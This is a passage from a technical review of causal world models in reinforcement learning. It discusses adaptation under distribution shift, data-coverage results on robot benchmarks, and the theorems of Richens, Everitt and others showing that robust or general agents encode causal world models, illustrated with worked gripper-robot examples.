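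CSR adapted with far less data than the first task required, but this isn't zero-shot transfer. It also doesn't show that varied data would have failed, because the agents trained on the tasks one after another. Testing that would require a comparison with Dreamer trained on all four tasks together. An experiment on Atari games addresses the question more directly because it removed only CSR's learned masks, which specify the causal arrows. Without the masks, the agents learned more slowly and earned less reward.

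A high prediction error doesn't always mean that a variable is missing. If half of the pushes on the block start to fail at random, a push of 4 moves the block by 4 or by 0. The best single prediction is 2, with a squared error of 4, and no new variable can reduce it. CSR's search should show that adding variables doesn't help, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the search is slow because each step trains models of different sizes. They prove that the change factors are identifiable when transitions are linear. They have no proof for the nonlinear case, but in their nonlinear experiments the learned factors also rose or fell steadily with the true values.

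### Planning with beliefs about what changed

A more explicit approach is to list the possible interventions and keep track of how probable each one is. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning Under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, develop this for partially observable MDPs with a known causal graph. Their agent maintains a joint belief b(s, σ) about the state s and the shift σ, which alters one or more mechanisms. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

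b′(s′, σ) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a, σ) · b(s, σ)

where the sum runs over the previous states s.

Suppose a robot considers three possibilities equally likely: nothing has changed, the block's mass is now 2 instead of 1, or half of all pushes fail. It pushes with a force of 4 and the block moves by 4. This rules out the heavier mass and raises the probability that nothing has changed to 2/3. A second success raises it to 4/5. If the first push had moved the block by 2, the robot would have known the block was heavier.

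Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that, for a finite number of steps, the best achievable value remains a piecewise linear and convex function of this belief. Standard planners for partially observable problems depend on this property. If the goal is at 2 and the block is heavy with probability p, a push of 4 is worth p, because it works only for a heavy block. A push of 2, followed by another if the block stops at 1, is worth 1 − 0.1p. Each plan's value is a straight line in p, and the best value is the higher of the two lines, which makes it piecewise linear and convex. The robot should push with 4 once p exceeds 10/11, or about 91%.

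The theorem allows the standard algorithms to be used but doesn't make them fast. With 100 states and 50 possible shifts, the agent has to track 5,000 probabilities. The agent also needs the causal model and a list of shifts in advance, and any shift it initially gives a probability of zero stays at zero whatever it observes. The paper contains no experiments.

Different shifts can also produce identical data. In an example from Ceriscioli and Mohan, a fair coin changes so that it lands heads 75% of the time. This could happen because half of the tails turn into heads, or because all tails turn into heads and half of the heads turn into tails. Flipping this coin can never distinguish the two changes. But a coin that originally always landed heads would still do so after the first change, and would land heads only half the time after the second.

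### What more data and better objectives achieve

Nobody can list every shift in a large, varied environment, so it matters in practice how much broad training data can do. Hansen and Wang argue that errors in world models are mainly a problem of data coverage. They developed three warning signals for the model they trained on 200 simulated tasks. One decodes a predicted state into an image, encodes that image and measures how much the state has changed. All three signals had a strong negative correlation with the quality of predicted video (about −0.8).

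They then tested the model on ten unseen tasks, where a random policy scored 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1. The next table shows the results after further training on 50 trajectories per task.

| Additional data | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.276 |
| No movement | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen to trigger a warning signal | 0.325 |
| Expert | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
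| All sources combined | 0.390 |

Broad training transferred to some extent, since even without any new data the model did better than random actions. But adding 50 trajectories of random actions lowered the score, while adding 50 targeted ones raised it. Each score comes from three episodes per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Much of the difficulty was in perception. The model's image encoder and decoder accurately reproduced images of familiar tasks (38.3 decibels, where higher is better) but not of unseen ones (17.3). For example, the decoder redrew an unseen maze with the walls of a maze from training. An off-the-shelf encoder trained on much more data reproduced the unseen tasks almost as well (36.6) as the model's own encoder did after further training (38.0). Varied data was therefore effective for reproducing appearance.

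The coverage explanation is compatible with a causal one. A model with the right causal inputs also makes errors where it lacks data. The improvements above came from data on the test tasks themselves, all of which were simulated.

The training objective can matter too. In *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model called OneWM to predict video and generate actions. "Causal" refers only to order in time, as it did for the video-based robot controller described earlier, and OneWM doesn't learn a causal graph. It is relevant because it sometimes predicts video from the actions the robot really took, while two otherwise similar models predicted video without actions or from actions corrupted with noise.

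The test was LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with altered conditions. These are success rates in per cent:

| What changed | No actions | Noisy actions | OneWM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background | 54.0 | 53.1 | 57.3 |
| Camera | 11.1 | 10.8 | 18.4 |
| Wording of the instruction | 73.9 | 70.3 | 79.6 |
| Lighting | 84.2 | 81.9 | 79.9 |
| Layout | 62.4 | 63.1 | 71.1 |
| Robot's starting position | 47.7 | 49.7 | 47.8 |
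| Sensor noise | 50.4 | 48.3 | 67.1 |
| Overall | 53.4 | 52.5 | 59.3 |

Learning what specific actions do helped with most changes, especially sensor noise, but not with lighting or the robot's starting position. All three models started from a large pretrained video model, yet they rarely worked with a new camera position. Pretraining on highly varied video evidently didn't teach them to control this robot from a new angle.

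The mix of training objectives also mattered. By default, 15% of OneWM's training examples supplied all the true actions and 25% supplied the first part of the sequence. When Su and colleagues raised these shares to 25% and 45%, overall success on LIBERO-Plus fell to 38.0%, even though the predicted images were about as accurate as before. They suggest that the model was no longer trained enough on generating actions from scratch, as it must when controlling a robot.

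### Where variation is enough and where it fails

The results of Prasanna et al. and Röder et al. give fairly clear evidence that varied training data can replace explicit causal structure in one kind of case. If training varies the relevant properties over the range the agent will meet, and the agent can observe or infer them, a flexible model does about as well as one given the true context. Explicit structure adds little in such cases, at least in tasks with one or two varying properties.

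Each added property multiplies the number of combinations that the training data must cover. A hundred random contexts cover two properties about as densely as a grid with ten values per property, but they cover six only as densely as a grid with about two values per property. Sparse coverage is harmless if the properties act separately, as the 20 irrelevant features did. But an effect that requires one particular combination of ten two-valued properties occurs in only one of every 1,024 random contexts on average. Nam and colleagues consider it unrealistic in many control problems to cover all combinations of states and actions. They instead require that the inputs to each mechanism be familiar from training, which is enough only if the model has learned the right mechanisms.

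Varied training data also can't help with a property that nobody thought to vary. In the FourRooms study by Mesbah and Wu, randomising the training room's position would have been easy, but someone would have had to think of doing it. Real robots' surroundings have many properties that no simulator includes. The low scores on Ball-in-Cup show that varying a property over too narrow a range can fail in much the same way.

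Finally, the agent may not be able to infer the context in time. If the goal is at 2, the hidden mass is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and only one push is allowed, no amount of training raises the expected return above 0.5, whereas a robot with a scale can get 1. DALI has a related weakness at the start of each episode, when its window of recent experience is mostly filled with zeros. Röder and colleagues also assume that the context stays fixed throughout an episode. If it changed every 20 steps, a window of 50 steps would always mix data from at least three contexts. Even in a long episode, a cautious agent might not learn the context, because it learns nothing about the mass of a block it never pushes.

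## Must an agent that adapts well have a causal model?

Richens and Everitt prove that, for a certain class of tasks, an agent must have a causal model to adapt well. If an agent makes good decisions after every intervention in a large enough set, its decisions determine a causal model of the environment. This holds for any architecture and any training method, including training on randomised environments, which can produce agents that handle many new contexts without being given a causal graph.

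The "good regulator theorem" of Conant and Ashby (1970) shows that some optimal controller of a system is a deterministic function of the system's state. Such a function can be trivial, for instance one that gives the same action in every state. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem is therefore much weaker than the similar claim people have often taken it to prove, that any good controller must contain a model of the system it controls.

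### A robot that chooses its gripper

Richens and Everitt study tasks with a single decision, a utility for the agent to maximise, and any number of environment variables, some of which the agent may observe before it decides. The following example has two environment variables, and its main probabilities come from Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*.

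Before each block arrives, a robot sets its gripper for a light block or a heavy one. It earns a reward of 1 if the setting is right and 0 otherwise. Half the blocks are pine and half are oak. Light blocks make up 70% of the pine blocks but only 10% of the oak blocks.

Someone may intervene on the wood or the mass. The robot learns what the intervention is, but not how the block turned out. An outside observer knows the variables and the reward, but not the probabilities or whether wood affects mass. The observer can only ask the robot which setting it would choose under each intervention.

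The theorems rest on two main assumptions:

- The decision doesn't influence any environment variable that affects the utility. Here, setting the gripper doesn't change the block.
- No single policy is best for every distribution of the environment variables. If all blocks were light, the robot should choose "light", and if all were heavy, "heavy".

The interventions are all local interventions, which do not depend on the values of other variables, and all mixtures of them. They also include hiding some of the agent's observations. The environment variables must include every common cause, but the agent need not observe them all.

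### Reading a probability from a switch

If someone makes every block pine, the best setting is "light", which earns 0.7 on average, compared with 0.3 for "heavy". This answer tells the observer only that more than half of pine blocks are light. To find the exact share, the observer mixes two interventions. With probability q someone makes the block pine, and otherwise someone makes it heavy. The expected rewards are

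- "light": 0.7q
- "heavy": 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q

The "heavy" and "light" settings are equally good at q = 5/7, or about 0.71. An optimal robot chooses "heavy" below this value and "light" above it. An observer who sees only where the robot switches can work out x, the share of pine blocks that are light. The two settings are equally good when xq = 1 − xq, so x = 1/(2q) = 0.7.

The same trick works for any two decisions. Let L be the advantage of the first decision under the intervention of interest, and G the advantage of the second under an intervention that fixes all the variables. The switch comes at

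q* = G/(G + L)

The observer can work out G from the utility function, and q* then gives L. In the example, G is 1 and L is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Here are the results for all three cases:

| Intervention on wood | Best setting | Mixed with | Robot switches at q | Inferred share of light blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pine | Light | All heavy | 5/7 | 0.7 |
| All oak | Heavy | All light | 5/9 | 0.1 |
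| None | Heavy | All light | 5/6 | 0.4 |

If p is the share of pine, the last row gives 0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.4, so p = 1/2. The observer now knows every probability in the model.

The switches also show which way the causal arrow points. Suppose the supplier picks the mass first and then chooses a wood to suit it. If 40% of blocks are light, and the supplier makes 87.5% of the light ones and 25% of the heavy ones from pine, ordinary records look the same as before. But forcing the wood to be pine or oak now has no effect on the mass, so the robot should switch at 5/6 in both cases. A robot with the wrong causal direction would switch at the wrong mixtures and lose reward.

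For longer chains of causes, the proof works backwards from the utility. The observer first finds the mechanisms of the utility's direct causes, then uses them to find the mechanisms of the causes behind those. At each step, interventions hold constant the variables that are not on the path. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition that to control the utility despite disturbances, an agent must take account of what affects it, then what affects those causes, and so on back through the graph.

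### Optimal agents and merely good ones

Theorem 1 shows that, for almost all tasks that meet the assumptions, an optimal agent's policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. These policies therefore almost always determine the effects of all interventions, which observational data almost never do (the causal hierarchy theorem).

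A variable can influence the utility through the agent's own observations. If the robot sees a block's colour before it sets the gripper, the colour affects the reward through the robot's choice. The workshop's painting rule can then also be deduced from the best policies, even though paint has no effect on mass.

As in the causal hierarchy theorem, "almost all" allows for exceptions that depend on exact coincidences. For example, if a variable changes only how widely an outcome varies, and the best decision depends only on the outcome's average, no decision would reveal that variable's mechanism.

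Theorem 2 allows the agent some regret. If the robot may lose up to 0.1 in expected reward, it can switch anywhere between q = 0.64 and q = 0.79 in the pine case, so the observer's estimate of the share of light blocks can range from 0.64 to 0.78. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small regret, the error in each estimated probability grows at most in proportion to the regret.

The observer can also miss weak arrows. If 65% of oak blocks were light, close to the 70% for pine, the robot could switch at the same mixture for both woods and stay within its permitted regret. The procedure leaves out the arrow in such cases, though every arrow it does draw is real.

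Theorem 3 is the converse: an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret under any soft intervention and for any utility that depends on the same variables. For example, the gripper robot's model could also be used to find a good policy for a robot rewarded for naming the wood.

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden binary variables, an arrow between them in a random direction, and a random utility function. The simulated agent chose at random between its two decisions whenever the worse one was within the permitted regret. When this limit was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the decisions before any shift, the procedure found the arrow's direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They calculated the agent's decisions from the true probabilities, so the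 simulation tests how well the procedure tolerates bad decisions, not whether a trained agent would make good ones.

### How demanding the conditions are

The agent in the theorems knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment, and who must assess their risks without trial and error. They argue that knowing the shift only makes the task easier. An agent that can adapt without this knowledge could also adapt with it, simply by ignoring it, so anything an agent needs when it knows the shift is also needed when it doesn't.

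The argument is sound, but few agents can adapt well without information about the shift. A gripper robot that knows nothing about the shift and observes nothing has to choose the same setting whether someone has made all the blocks light or all of them heavy, so its regret is 1 in one of the two cases. The theorem applies to an agent that infers the shift from experience using a contextual world model only if the agent's regret, including any from before it identifies the context, stays within the bound.

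The agent must also handle interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe. A binary variable has four local interventions: leave it alone, reverse it, set it to 0 or set it to 1. Ten binary variables have 4¹⁰ (about a million) combinations of these, not counting mixtures. The proof uses only some of them, but the number it needs still grows quickly.

Competence on a smaller set of shifts implies less knowledge. Suppose only three cases can occur: all pine, all oak or no change. The robot can then memorise the answers "light", "heavy" and "heavy". An observer can deduce from these answers that wood affects mass, because the best setting depends on the wood, but can deduce only that at least half of pine blocks are light. Richens and Everitt likewise expect that agents robust to fewer shifts would reveal some causal knowledge, though not a complete model.

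The agents in the earlier experiments often failed after a single change, so they are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The theorem therefore implies nothing about what they have learned.

### Decisions that change the environment

In an MDP, an action usually affects later rewards by changing the state. The first assumption rules this out, so the theorem doesn't cover a robot that pushes blocks. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that it does and give an algorithm that recovers a causal model from the optimal policies.

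The extension needs some prior knowledge of what the decision does. To see why, suppose that the choice of gripper affects which blocks the warehouse sends. If the robot chooses "light", the block is pine with probability a, and if it chooses "heavy", with probability b. The observer can still find the shares of light blocks among pine and oak, because fixing the wood cuts the arrow from the decision to the wood. But the observer can't find a and b. Without an intervention, the expected rewards are

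- "light": 0.1 + 0.6a
- "heavy": 0.9 − 0.6b

The difference is 0.6(a + b) − 0.8. Under every mixture of local interventions, the difference still depends only on a + b. An optimal robot therefore behaves the same when a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 as when both are 0.5, so it can adapt perfectly without knowing whether its choice affects the deliveries.

In a workshop version of the work, Ceriscioli and Mohan avoid this problem by assuming that the observer already knows which variables the decision affects directly, what else affects them, and with what probabilities. In one example, a sprinkler controller knows the month. The month affects the chance of rain, and rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the grass is wet. If the observer already knows how wet grass depends on rain and the sprinkler, the algorithm recovers the probability of rain in each month.

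This assumption is less restrictive in a sequential task. The algorithm takes two consecutive time steps and keeps the decision and reward of the later one. It replaces the earlier decision with a random choice that follows a fixed policy, so the earlier action becomes another environment variable, and the algorithm can recover its effects on the next state. The observer needs to know only how an action affects other variables within the same time step, and in many MDPs it has no such effects.

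If the rules stay the same over time, two steps are enough to determine the whole transition function, along with the arrows between variables in the same step. If the rules change, the result may hold only for the steps examined. For example, irrigation would appear to have no effect on a farm's soil over two days in the rainy season, because the soil is already wet.

The workshop version treats fully observed MDPs as a special case of partially observable ones. It requires discrete variables and a reward that depends directly on the action. It keeps only the reward from the later time step, so the observer has to ask the agent which action is best for that reward. An agent that maximises its return over many steps may choose a different action, so the observer can't read the answers directly from its ordinary behaviour.

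The number of questions can also become very large. The worst-case running time contains the factor bⁿ, where n is the number of variables and b is the largest number of values any of them can take. For 20 binary variables, this factor is over a million. The workshop version also requires optimal policies and leaves the case of agents with some regret to future work.

When several agents share an environment and one of them is robust, an observer can, under further conditions, recover the causal model from that agent's policies and use it to calculate the best policies for the others.

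### Many goals in one MDP

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment is a fully observed MDP without a set reward. It has finitely many states, at least two actions and constant transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The earlier block task fails this last condition because a block that overshoots can't return, so we now suppose the robot can carry it back.

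A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a position, pushing, and seeing the block move, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ achieves each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability.

Suppose that a push from the starting position moves the block with unknown probability P. An observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

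- Press a green button, then push the block from the start 25 times, with at most k successes.
- Press a red button, then push the block from the start 25 times, with more than k successes.

The agent can't influence whether a push works, so it should press the button that goes with the more likely outcome, which is red when k is small and green when k is large. The best choice switches at the median number of successes, close to 25P.

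If P = 0.5, the chance of at most 11 successes is 0.345, and the chance of at most 12 is exactly 0.5. An optimal agent therefore starts to choose green at k = 12 or k = 13. The observer divides this value of k by 25 and estimates P as 0.48 or 0.52.

Richens and colleagues prove that, for goals up to depth n, the observer can estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

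Each attempt takes two subgoals and the button takes one, so 25 attempts have a depth of 51. With P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, but the actual error is only 0.02. At k = 11, choosing green would give less than 90% of red's success probability, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same place as an optimal one.

Longer goals can offset a higher failure rate. With a failure rate of 0.9 and a depth of 451, the error bound is again 0.105. The bound is larger relative to the probability when an event is rare. For P = 0.01, a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, it is 0.021, twice the probability itself. Such an agent may have learned nothing about a collision that happens once in a hundred pushes.

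If an agent pursues only goals that it must reach in the next step, its policy gives an observer no useful bound on any transition probability. The gripper robot's single decisions revealed its model because the observer could vary the odds by mixing interventions. In a fixed environment, the observer has to vary the odds by setting goals that require different numbers of successes over many attempts.

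Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on recordings of random behaviour. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered transition probabilities would be accurate. They were still fairly accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

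### One MDP or the whole family

The 2025 theorem lets us recover the effects of the agent's actions in a single MDP, but not what would happen in the other members of the family. If every block has m = 1, an agent can reach every goal as reliably as possible without knowing how a block with m = 2 would move.

The same is true of arrows between variables in the same time step. Suppose each step brings a new block that is either light and blue or heavy and red. The transition function gives the probability of each kind, but these probabilities are the same whether mass determines colour or colour determines mass. An agent can pursue new goals without knowing which determines the other, but it needs to know this to cope with blocks being repainted. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

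The 2025 proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below 1/2. Some such limit is necessary because an agent that knows nothing about P can flip a coin to choose between the red and green buttons and succeed with probability 1/2, which is at least half of the best possible probability.

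The guarantee for random agents is weaker. In the example with 25 attempts, P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound rises from 0.105 to 0.19.

Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent has to master. Written out as sequences of subgoals, "at most k successes" and its alternative together contain every possible order of 25 successes and failures, or about 34 million sequences. In the new version, a goal offers a choice between only two sequences, which can still be informative. For example, if an optimal agent would rather attempt two successes in a row than one failure, then P² is at least 1 − P, so P is at least about 0.62. The error in the new version shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

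A further result covers partially observed environments, for which Richens and colleagues had left open what an agent would need to know about hidden variables.

### Does the agent use the model?

Calculating a model from an agent's policy doesn't show that the agent contains a predictor and uses it. The gripper robot could look up its decisions in a long table, with entries such as "for pine mixed with heavy, switch at 5/7". An observer can convert this entry into the probability 0.7, but the robot never needs to. If a world model is a predictor that an agent can use to plan, the table isn't a world model, even though it holds the same information.

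Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning. But they argue that an agent can't become competent at enough long goals without learning how its environment works, so model-free training doesn't remove the need to learn this. They add that a network computes its policy from its internal activations, so the information must be present in those activations too.

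This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to avoid learning the dynamics, but it doesn't settle how the agent stores what it has learned. There is some reason to expect more than a table, since a table for a million combinations of interventions needs a million entries, while ten mechanisms can generate all the answers. But this is a practical argument, and the theorems would apply to a table too.

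To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to experiment on its internals. Richens and Everitt cite a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, which is evidence that the language model uses it. Richens and colleagues warn that such tests risk circularity, because assuming that an agent responds correctly to interventions on its model comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. The risk is smaller when the experimenters observe the response instead of assuming it.

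An agent's explicit world model can also differ from the model implied by its policy. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, for example, earned high rewards despite inaccurate predictions. Conversely, an agent with an excellent world model may plan so badly that it violates the regret bound, and the procedure could then fail to recover that model. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure returns the agent's own model, whether or not it is accurate, if we instead assume that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to that model.

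It also matters when the agent acquires the causal information. Richens and Everitt's proof requires a policy for each intervention but doesn't restrict how the agent gets those policies. If an agent retrains after every intervention, its policies together still determine the causal model, but the information may have come from the new training data. Only zero-shot transfer shows that the agent already had the model when the intervention took place.

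### Will ordinary training produce such an agent?

All these theorems assume an agent that is already competent. Whether training can produce one depends partly on the data. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier that predicts a label from features that the label causes. As with the snapshots of mass and colour, even a large dataset doesn't generally show which causes which. A classifier that stays accurate after interventions on either must have this information, so solving the transfer problem also requires causal discovery.

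Unlabelled data from the new environments can help determine the causal direction. If an intervention on the labels changes the distribution of the features, the labels must influence the features. Without such data or a further assumption, the direction remains unknown. Similarly, if a model still works after someone repaints the blocks, that is because of a built-in assumption or luck.

The theorems therefore also imply that no training method can guarantee low regret under all the interventions if the available data and assumptions can't determine the causal model. This holds for neural networks too, whatever other regularities they exploit.

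Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, since it can't do well in all of them without one. They add that this incentive doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a model. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, lists as an open question how the way an agent is trained, such as in separate episodes or continually, affects the causal knowledge it acquires. In *CausalWorld*, agents trained with every property varying at once had such an incentive but learned no useful skill.
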